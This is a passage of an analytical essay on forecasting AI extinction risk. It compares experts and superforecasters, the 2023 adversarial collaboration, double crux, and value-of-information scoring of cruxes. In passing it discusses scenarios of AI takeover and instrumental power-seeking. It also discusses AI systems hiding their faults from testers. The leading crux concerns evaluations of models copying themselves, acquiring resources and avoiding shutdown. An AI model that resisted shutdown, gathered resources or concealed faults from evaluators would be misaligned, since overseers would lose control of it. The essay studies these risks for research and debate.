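| AI's score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI's gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
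| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts gave each of these outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters' did. Someone who found the two groups' expectations about AI progress equally plausible in 2022 should therefore now favor the experts' by at least two to one. Multiplying the four ratios together would overstate the evidence, because the results probably share one cause, the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models.

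The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI this happened to be right.

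In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July.

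Experts made some large errors too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd, despite being more bullish about AI than most forecasters, had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

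Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most of the median forecasts in a survey about benchmarks at the end of 2025 were close. For instance, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best AI scored 40.7. Most forecasters in Todd's review were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

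### Convergence without a tournament

Superforecasters seem to have noticed how fast AI was moving. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer project in which the same institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In the summer of 2025, the panel forecast how much AI will matter by 2040, on a scale where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The panel answered the same question again the following spring.

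The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times, nine months apart. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them fell by about half. The superforecasters have overtaken the experts on some questions. The panel defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. If AGI arrives before 2100, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

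These people were answering surveys, not trying to persuade each other, so nine months of news may have narrowed a gap that four months of argument did not. The comparison is loose, though, because the new panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, and they may have been closer to the superforecasters from the start. More importantly, the question was how much AI will matter, not whether it will do harm. A superforecaster can come to share the experts' view of how powerful AI will be and remain much less worried about it. Nearly 70 per cent of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of the experts.

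### What 2025 can reveal about 2100

Worried and unworried people mostly expected similar things in the near term, so near-term accuracy is not a good guide to who is right about extinction. Karger's team compared the third of participants who were most worried about AI with the third who were least worried, and found hardly any short-run questions on which their median forecasts were far apart. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on the 38 questions, it found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk.

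The questions also covered only part of the dispute. Benchmark scores are evidence of what AI can do, but the two groups disagreed more about whether researchers will manage to align powerful systems and whether governments will keep people from using dangerous ones. A forecaster could predict the scores perfectly and still know very little about those two issues.

The next answers, due in 2030, may show more clearly which group forecast better. One question is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent. If he does, that will be strong evidence for the experts' view of how fast AI would develop, but again only weak evidence about the danger.

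Even waiting until 2100 might not settle the question of extinction. The superforecasters gave a 99.62 per cent chance that AI would not wipe out humanity by then, and the experts gave 97 per cent. If humanity survives, the result will favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.03 to 1.

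## Does disagreement persist after each side can state the other's case?

After the tournament, the two sides might still not have understood each other. Scott Alexander suggested this in July 2023 in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion "in the middle of a dozen other questions" probably wasn't enough to absorb them.

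The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most direct test of this question so far in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed almost as much as before.

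### Eight weeks with the other side

Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction by AI this century below 1 per cent and explained their forecasts well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10 per cent. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and looked for people who could present the case for concern clearly.

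Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy producing less than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI ran the world and people lived comfortably would not count.

The organisers paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median member of the concerned group spent 31. Sceptics had more to read, including a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century. Most of them also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question experts on AI risk, including one from DeepMind. The study is therefore a tougher test of the idea that sceptics don't know the concerned group's arguments than of the idea that the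 concerned group doesn't know the sceptics' arguments.

Every two weeks, each participant had a one-hour video call with a member of the other group. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for questions whose answers would change their minds. A moderator steered most of the calls. The rest of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on points of disagreement and stepped in a few times when an exchange turned combative. This format was much closer to a dialogue than to a debate. But the four calls gave each participant only about four hours of live conversation, roughly what the teenagers at Seeds of Peace had in just over two days.

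Even so, people sometimes came to understand each other better on the forum. Eve, a sceptic (all names are aliases), posted against a famous thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible kills everyone to free up resources. Eve argued that real engineers would cap the reward and limit the time and cost, so the machine would gain nothing from such a plan. Wesley, from the concerned group, replied that worried researchers mostly don't hold the view Eve was attacking, and linked to a paper on why systems with capped goals might seek power too. Eve accused Wesley of "pattern-matching". Wesley explained at some length why the paper applied, and Eve eventually took the blame for the discussion becoming so heated.

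By then their disagreement was fairly clear. Eve accepted that a badly designed system might steal, break laws and even get people killed. Wesley thought the same behaviour in a powerful enough system would leave people with very little control over their world, and Eve didn't see how it could lead to that.

### Why the forecasts moved

The sceptical group's median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The gap narrowed a little on every measure, with the ratio between the medians falling from 250 to 167 and the difference in log-odds from 2.52 to 2.32. But very little of the narrowing seems to have come from one side persuading the other.

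The whole fall in the concerned group's median, from 25 to 20 per cent, comes from one participant's response to the news. With eleven people in the group, the median is the middle person's forecast, and the same person was in the middle at the start and at the end. This person lowered their forecast because people had taken the risk more seriously in recent months than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react.

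Five others in the concerned group also lowered their forecasts, and nobody in it raised theirs.

| Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without causing extinction |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public concern makes a slowdown more likely |
| 25% | 20% | People took the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | The record of humans wiping out related species is less bleak than expected |
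| 21% | 18% | Regulation now seems likely to reduce the risk |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

Rosenberg and colleagues count three of these six as responses to policy. One of the three, who went from 21 to 18 per cent, had been "thinking a bit more deeply about AI regulation". The study may have encouraged that thinking.

The drop from 65 to 55 per cent is the clearest case of discussion changing a forecast in this group, since the participant credited the forum. However, this person had come to put more weight on futures in which AI takes over and people survive, at least for a while. Those futures fall outside the study's definition of catastrophe, but Ines would count them as doom. The participant had not become more confident that people would stay in control.

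Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Their mean forecast fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent even though their median rose. One sceptic became more worried about instrumental convergence after a discussion, but then decided that regulation was likely to slow AI down and ended at 2 per cent, down from 3. Another doubled their forecast after noticing that most people's were higher.

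One sceptic started with a forecast of one in 100 million. On a call, they guessed that they had a 50 per cent chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards. Then, in the sceptic's words, "the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." The sceptic was right, because a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts a person expects to make later. If Piotr says 1 per cent today but thinks he is equally likely to say 1 or 3 per cent next year, he should already be saying 2 per cent. The sceptic multiplied the forecast by ten, and later by ten again with, by their own account, very little logic. The conversation had exposed a real inconsistency, but the new forecast of one in a million was still far below 20 per cent.

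The six people who moved in the same direction had all been reading the same news, so their changes were not independent. If the changes had been independent, and each person equally likely to go up or down, all six would have moved the same way about one time in 32. The organisers could have separated the effect of the news from that of the discussions by asking similar people to forecast in April and again in May without talking to the other side. No group debated, so nobody can say whether a debate would have moved people more or less.

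The choice of participants also made large changes unlikely. Anyone already persuaded by the tournament's arguments could not join as a sceptic. People who were undecided or had never looked into the subject might have changed their views much more.

Adversarial collaborations between scientists don't usually end with one side converting the other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and about 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had new results from joint studies to consider, while the AI forecasters had mostly each other's arguments about events decades away.

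### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end of the project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view. The table summarises these arguments.

| Case | In the words of those who hold it | As their opponents summarised it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Many things would have to go wrong in a short time | Several things, many of them unprecedented, would all have to go wrong |
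| Lower risk | Killing everyone is hard | Killing everyone is hard, even if killing many people isn't |
| Lower risk | Theory shouldn't count for too much without real examples | The case for risk is mostly theoretical |
| Lower risk | People will probably solve alignment and control | People have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| Lower risk | There is too little evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people | Missing |
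| Lower risk | 2100 is too soon | Missing |
| Higher risk | Many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | Missing |
| Higher risk | Past rates are a poor guide to a technology like this | Past rates are a poor guide to unprecedented situations |
| Higher risk | AI is improving fast | AI has improved fast, often faster than people predicted |
| Higher risk | Instrumental convergence is likely | Instrumental convergence may be likely |
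| Higher risk | Alignment is hard and nobody knows how to do it | Alignment is technically difficult |
| Higher risk | Short-term incentives may make laboratories careless | Incentives may make developers less cautious |
| Higher risk | No direct counterpart | Powerful technology that people understand poorly is risky in itself |
| Higher risk | Mentioned much less often | Caution is wise even if disaster is unlikely |

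Most of the arguments match. A basic misunderstanding would have shown up here, such as sceptics thinking the other side was afraid of chatbots, or the concerned group thinking sceptics considered AI a fad. The concerned group's summary lacks two arguments that some of its members did mention in their answers. A few touched on whether an AI would have any reason to kill everyone, and two mentioned how long businesses take to adopt new technology.

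The sceptics' summary left out a more important difference, which was the outcome each side treated as the default. Teshi, in the concerned group, had explained on the forum that sceptics start from survival and multiply together the chances of everything that would have to go wrong. Teshi and others in the concerned group started from catastrophe and asked what would have to go right. Suppose there are five such things, each with a 40 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is about 1 per cent, which is the chance of catastrophe under the sceptics' approach and the chance of survival under the concerned group's.

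A sceptic could accept nearly every other argument in the table, multiply the probabilities, and still arrive at a tiny risk. Someone who leaves out this argument therefore misses much of the reason the concerned group's forecasts are so high. The sceptics instead stressed that caution is wise even if disaster is unlikely, perhaps because that is what would worry them. A person can accept that reason for worry while putting the risk at 0.1 per cent.

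But this shouldn't count too heavily against the sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant, Yael, giving the missing argument in the survey, and in just three words: "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". Each person could name only three arguments, so a sceptic might have understood this one well but not ranked it among the best.

### A harder test of understanding

A person can write a good summary without being able to think as an opponent does. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter standard in 2011, which he called the ideological Turing test. Alan Turing had suggested judging a machine by whether people could tell its written answers from a human's. In Caplan's version, someone answers questions as if they held the opposing view, and passes if people who really hold that view can't pick out the impostor.

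For AI risk, researchers could mix eleven essays by sceptics posing as worried people with eleven by people who are worried, and ask other worried people to sort them. If the judges got only about half right, they would be doing no better than chance. Passing this test is harder than the survey because an impostor has to know which arguments matter most to believers and which ones they would find embarrassing. If the judges could ask questions, the impostor would also have to answer objections that no summary covers.

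Some of the survey answers might have passed as the work of someone on the other side. The sceptic Blake listed the concerned group's best arguments as if he or she belonged to that group, complaining of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence. A sceptic who gave caution about unlikely disasters as a main reason for concern would probably have been recognised as a sceptic.

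Someone could pass the test by mimicking the other side's jargon, or fail it despite understanding the other side completely because they write like a forecaster. But the test is judged by people who hold the view, whereas in the 2023 study the organisers decided that the summaries matched and gave nobody a score.

Participants also weren't asked directly whether the other side had understood them, but how satisfied they were with the other group. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied or very satisfied and one was dissatisfied, while in the concerned group six were satisfied and three were not. These answers are weak evidence of whether participants felt understood, because people can be satisfied with a pleasant group that hasn't understood them. In their comments, some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

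One recorded call shows how much a summary can miss. Wesley asked Blake whether AI far more capable than people would be harmless, or would be dangerous but not arrive this century. Blake didn't rule out either possibility. Wesley couldn't see how anyone could leave both open and still put the risk at one in a thousand, and told Blake, "I really don't understand how to hold all three of them in my head."

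Wesley's puzzle has a possible answer, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose Blake saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would become dangerous enough in time, and a 10 per cent chance that it would then turn on people. Together these give a 1 per cent chance, ten times Blake's forecast. But Blake had also said that people are diverse and hard to wipe out, and that societies would have a say in what happened. A 90 per cent chance that one of these would prevent the worst would lower the result to 0.1 per cent. Blake's view was therefore probably consistent, but neither of them had worked this out before time ran short. The moderator thought the confusion was productive but had to move on.

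On the forum, Pascal, from the concerned group, got further by asking short questions. Pascal asked why sceptics thought AI was so much more likely to kill 60 per cent of people than to kill nearly everyone, and whether this was because killing everyone is harder or because an AI would be less likely to want to. Pascal had assumed that an AI able to kill most people would wait until it could kill the rest. Ike answered that an AI that powerful would have no reason to fear the survivors, and Kim added that the AIs most able to exterminate people would have the least need to. Pascal, who until then had treated what an AI wants as separate from what it can do, replied, "Oh interesting." The exchange showed Pascal a part of the sceptics' reasoning that the one-line summary "killing everyone is hard" leaves out.

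Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach. They call their evidence against the misunderstanding explanation "moderate" in the body of their report and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The study makes it hard to believe that people like these disagree mainly because they haven't heard or can't follow each other's arguments, but it doesn't rule out that a subtler misunderstanding, like Wesley's, accounts for some of the gap. It also can't show whether the pairs who understood each other best disagreed least, because it has no score for each person's understanding.

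### What still divided them

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at the mental work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median probability was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent in the concerned group. They disagreed about how quickly this would change the world. The organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

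Sceptics gave several reasons for the extra four centuries. They argued that self-driving cars had shown that the last few tasks can remain unsolved long after a machine has mastered the rest. They also expected robots to lag behind software, and thought an AI would need physical abilities to gain control of physical resources. Societies might also develop powerful AI but not use it widely, because of its cost or by choice. The median sceptic put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 20 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the concerned group.

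The groups were even further apart on economic growth. The median member of the concerned group gave a 43 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2 per cent. Every sceptic gave a lower chance than anyone in the concerned group. These forecasts date from spring 2023, and superforecasters have since come to expect more of AI.

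These forecasts reflected a disagreement about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps that nobody could check against experience. Blake pointed to earlier predictions of disaster, such as the population bomb and the Y2K computer bug, which had sounded well reasoned but failed because the world was more complicated than the theory. Members of the concerned group thought such cases were a poor guide to something so new, or chose different ones, and several pointed to what had happened to other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared.

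Wesley explained the difference by describing a driver whose accelerator has jammed. The car keeps going faster, but the driver is still steering and hasn't hit anything so far. One observer therefore predicts that the driver will be fine. Another is sure the car will crash but can't say how. Blake partly accepted the comparison and wouldn't have been surprised by a crash, but thought that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting that the car would crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1.

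Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely alongside something much more intelligent than themselves.

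Rosenberg and colleagues say that the worried and the sceptical often talk past each other, even though they know each other's arguments, because they find different kinds of answers convincing. A worried person who asks where an argument fails may be told only that long-range predictions usually fail. A sceptic who asks exactly how an AI would kill everyone may get more theory.

Nobody knows why people prefer one way of reasoning to the other. Rosenberg and colleagues mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. They noticed that sceptics spent longer on each question and were better at meeting deadlines, but this doesn't show that the sceptics are right about AI.

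### Similar odds over a thousand years

The groups disagreed much less when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of at least half the world's population, and a severe fall in well-being. A fall counted as severe if people in the median country rated their lives below 4 out of 10, compared with an actual figure of about 5.7.

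| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40 per cent, but medians of separate answers don't have to sum to the median for the whole. Either way, the two groups gave similar odds of severe harm. The sceptics spread the danger over the whole millennium, while the concerned group put nearly all of it in this century, apparently because they thought that people who survived powerful AI would be fairly safe afterwards.

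The groups agreed less than this suggests, though, because they had different harms in mind. For the years before 2100, they also estimated the probability of each outcome separately. The concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5 per cent, and the sceptics' to about 0.06 per cent. For a severe fall in well-being without mass death, the sceptics' medians add up to 6.5 per cent and the concerned group's to 3. So nearly all of the sceptics' 7.6 per cent was for futures in which humanity survives but people are miserable or many have died. The groups didn't give separate estimates for later centuries, so we can't tell how much of the sceptics' 30 per cent was for extinction.

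The two groups also disagreed about the risk of mass death this century. The median member of the concerned group saw a 32 per cent chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic saw a 1 per cent chance. Several sceptics still objected to the idea that they weren't worried. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," Gus wrote. Blake thought a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity and a 25 per cent chance were both "too damn high", so governments should respond to either in the same way.

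## How can opponents find out what would change their minds?

Blake and Wesley ran out of time before they had worked out which belief kept one forecast low and the other high. In a technique called double crux, finding that belief is the purpose of the conversation. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed the technique, and *Double Crux* (Sabien, 2017) explained it to the public.

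### Looking for a double crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main dispute. A double crux does this for both people. Suppose Ines believes a statement, A, and Piotr doesn't. They look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about. Ines would give up A if B turned out to be false, and Piotr would accept A if B turned out to be true. It helps if B is more concrete than A and easier to check.

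Sabien lists five steps, which Ines and Piotr might follow like this:

1. They find a disagreement. A difference in confidence is enough, so Ines's P(doom) of 20 per cent and Piotr's of 1 per cent will do.
2. They make it specific. They settle on "There is at least a one in ten chance that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2100", which Ines accepts and Piotr rejects.
3. They each list their cruxes alone and then compare lists. Ines has written that a capable system will hide its faults, and Piotr has written that faults will show up while they are still small. They can treat this as one question.
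4. They imagine each answer and check whether it would really move them. Piotr has said that an early case of a system hiding its faults would make Ines's worry easier to believe. But when he pictures reading about one, he notices that he would expect the testers to learn from it. He would change his mind only if testers kept failing after years of practice, so they rewrite the statement to say that.
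5. They repeat the process on the new statement until they reach something they can research. They might arrive at the trial in which researchers plant hidden faults for a separate team to find, repeated every year on the best models.

Sabien counts finding B as progress even if B is still unsettled, because the two people now agree on what A depends on. Ines and Piotr, for example, started with a question about the year 2100 and ended with one that a laboratory could begin work on.

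In an ordinary argument, people guess what their opponent's view rests on and attack that, while hiding what their own view rests on. They can spend ten minutes proving a point that would never change the other person's mind. In a double crux, the listener can say straight away that the point doesn't matter to them. This takes trust. A speaker in Toronto who told the audience exactly what would refute their view would have shown the other team what to attack.

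Sabien also asks people to be curious, to accept that they may be wrong, and to believe that almost any well-defined question has a true answer. In Fisher's experiments, that last belief weakened when people were trying to learn.

The evidence that double crux works is thin. Sabien wrote that even clumsy attempts seemed to help, but admitted that CFAR hadn't worked out how people find cruxes, and asked readers for anecdotes. The version in CFAR's handbook, also by Sabien, is labelled "Preliminary/tentative". When a reader suggested that agreeing to disagree might work better, *How much will you bet that there aren't better strategies for resolving disagreement?* cited personal experience and CFAR's in reply. That is some evidence, but people who teach a technique to willing students are likely to see it at its best. A proper test would randomly assign some pairs to double crux and others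 to ordinary conversation.

Many beliefs also don't depend on a single question. Sabien gives the example of someone with eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. A P(doom) of 20 per cent is usually like that. Learning the answer to one question might move Ines to 17 per cent, which is worth knowing but isn't a change of mind. For beliefs like these, it's more useful to ask how much the answer to a question would move someone than whether the question is a crux.

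### Putting a number on a crux

In a 2023 adversarial collaboration, 11 sceptical and 11 concerned forecasters looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about AI risk. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned roughly eleven of the best into precise questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. They spent about an hour on each of four questions. All but one were about events by 2030.

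For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what probability of existential catastrophe they would give if it happened. The organisers then calculated the probability each person should give if it didn't happen, since a person's current forecast must equal the average of their forecasts in the two cases, weighted by how likely they think each case is.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with someone who gives catastrophe a 25 per cent chance and an event a 20 per cent chance. This person will lower their forecast of catastrophe to 6.2 per cent if the event happens and raise it to 29.7 per cent if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two forecasts average 25 per cent (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25).

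The value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Call the person's current forecast *u*, their forecast if the event happens *u*₁, their forecast if it doesn't *u*₀, and the probability of the event *c*. Then:

VOI = *c* × K(*u*₁, *u*) + (1 − *c*) × K(*u*₀, *u*)

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another:

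K(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

It has a fairly simple meaning. Suppose a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. K is then the improvement they can expect from switching from the old forecast *p* to the new one *q*, if *q* is right. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because they thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18. With base-ten logarithms, their example works out like this:

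| Outcome | Chance | New forecast | K | Chance × K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 20% | 6.2% | 0.0536 | 0.0107 |
| The event doesn't happen | 80% | 29.7% | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| Average forecast and total VOI | | 25% | | 0.0127 |

Most of the value comes from the less likely outcome, since that is the one that would surprise this person. A crystal ball that revealed whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a VOI of 0.244 for someone who puts the chance at 25 per cent, so this crux is worth about 5 per cent of the crystal ball. The best question for each member of the concerned group was typically worth about that share. The median sceptic's best question was worth nearly 10 per cent of the crystal ball, but a sceptic has much less uncertainty to remove.

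Some questions would also not change a forecaster's mind, whatever the answer. In the study's published data, the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, Eve gives a 15 per cent chance to a wave of costly and deadly cyberattacks, many of them using AI. Eve would put the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent whether or not the attacks happened, so the question's value of information (VOI) is zero for Eve.

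### Why a sceptic can't expect to be converted

The averaging rule limits how much anyone with a very low forecast can expect to change. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1 per cent thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of one day saying 1 per cent. Even if the forecast fell to zero in every other case, the average of these future forecasts would be 0.2 per cent, double the current forecast. To be consistent, the sceptic can therefore put the chance of ever reaching 1 per cent at no more than 10 per cent.

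Under this rule, a worried person can consistently expect a much higher chance of coming to share the other side's view than a sceptic can. Someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent could give up to a 76 per cent chance that they will later put it at 2 per cent, as long as they would become certain of catastrophe in the remaining cases. A consistent sceptic who expects the two sides to agree one day must therefore expect the worried side to move further.

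Sceptics can still be open-minded. They may be ready to raise their forecast a hundredfold if a particular event happens, but they can't also think that event is likely.

### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Counting two versions of it, the question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

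The researchers ranked shared cruxes by their value of discrimination (VOD), which measures how much less two people would disagree, on average, once they knew the answer. If their forecasts are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is:

D(*a*, *b*) = K(*a*, *b*) + K(*b*, *a*)

This equals the gap between the two probabilities multiplied by the gap between their log-odds, so it combines two of the ways of measuring convergence that gave such different results for the tournament. The VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they can expect later:

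VOD = D now − [*w* × D if the event happens + (1 − *w*) × D if it doesn't]

The two people usually disagree about how likely the event is, so *w* is a compromise between their probabilities (the geometric mean of their odds). A positive VOD means the answer should bring them closer together, and a negative one means it should push them further apart.

The median pair on this question was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group. Blake gave a 15 per cent chance that METR would find these abilities, and Yael gave 31.5 per cent. The compromise is 22.2 per cent.

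| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |
| Expected after the answer | | | 21.7 | 0.466 |

D falls by 5.35 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues apply the same percentage to the 22.7-point gap and report that it would shrink to 21.48. Averaging the gaps directly gives about 21.7, a fall of 4.6 per cent. On either figure, answering one of the best questions that 22 people found in eight weeks would leave about 95 per cent of this pair's disagreement in place.

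Even that small narrowing depends on whose probabilities we use. Under Yael's own probabilities, Yael's future forecasts must average 22.9 per cent, and Blake would barely move either way, so Yael should expect no narrowing. Blake thinks METR is less likely to find anything, and so should expect the gap to fall to about 20.9 points as Yael becomes less worried. The 5 per cent figure lies between these two expectations.

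If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, but the gap between them would widen in percentage points. The median sceptic's estimate would rise more than Blake's, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, but the median sceptic saw only a 1 per cent chance that METR would find the abilities. Most of the expected convergence comes from the case where METR has found nothing by 2030 and the concerned group is somewhat reassured.

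The questions may have done so little for several reasons. The years to 2030 are a small part of the period to 2100, and the participants may have missed better questions. They also forecast one event at a time, so nobody knows how much several surprises together would have changed their views.

People may also picture different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI might imagine a system that defeats a government trying to turn it off, while someone who doesn't might imagine one that only technically meets the question's criteria. James, a sceptic, thought models could pass METR's test "but only barely", and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards.

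### Different questions for each side

The questions that mattered most to one side usually mattered little to the other. The table shows the median value of some of the leading questions as a percentage of the crystal ball's value.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their P(doom) has halved | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2.04% | 0% |
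| Experts agree on a solution to alignment in principle | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology that could wipe out humanity by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |

The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know whether anyone would have the means to kill everybody and whether AI would do visible harm. The METR question is the only one that mattered much to both. But with eleven people on each side, the ranking of the questions is uncertain. When Rosenberg and colleagues redrew the groups at random from the same participants, the sceptics' top question ranked above any given other question only about three-quarters of the time.

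Each side's best question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This may be sensible, because if five careful researchers halve their estimates, they have probably learned something. But it doesn't help the two sides persuade each other. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven wouldn't change their forecast at all if those researchers changed their minds. Gus explained that the researchers think very differently and hadn't convinced him so far, so his response would depend on why they had changed their minds.

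Some popular topics were poor cruxes. The median person on each side would not change their estimate of the risk after learning whether the US economy grows by 4 per cent a year, whether the United States requires testing of AI systems before release, or whether AI becomes a partisan issue. People may have good reasons to argue about these questions, but the answers wouldn't bring them closer on extinction.

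People can draw opposite conclusions from the same event, even an important one. The concerned group's most informative question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year by 2070. If it did, ten of the 22 participants would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four would leave it unchanged. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI had arrived. Before betting on an event like this, two people should ask each other what they would conclude from it.

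Interviewing experts may produce better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much they would learn from each. Questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. One of the best asked whether AI systems would take away many people's access to money, voting or travel, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's population for over a year. It was judged 3.55 per cent as informative as knowing the final outcome for certain, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best of the popular questions. However, the method needs long interviews, and even these questions leave most of the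 uncertainty in place.

### One crux that has come true

Most of the 2023 questions run until 2030, but one of the events they covered seems to have happened already. The median sceptic gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem or another famous open problem in mathematics, and the median concerned participant gave 10 per cent. AI solved such a problem in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

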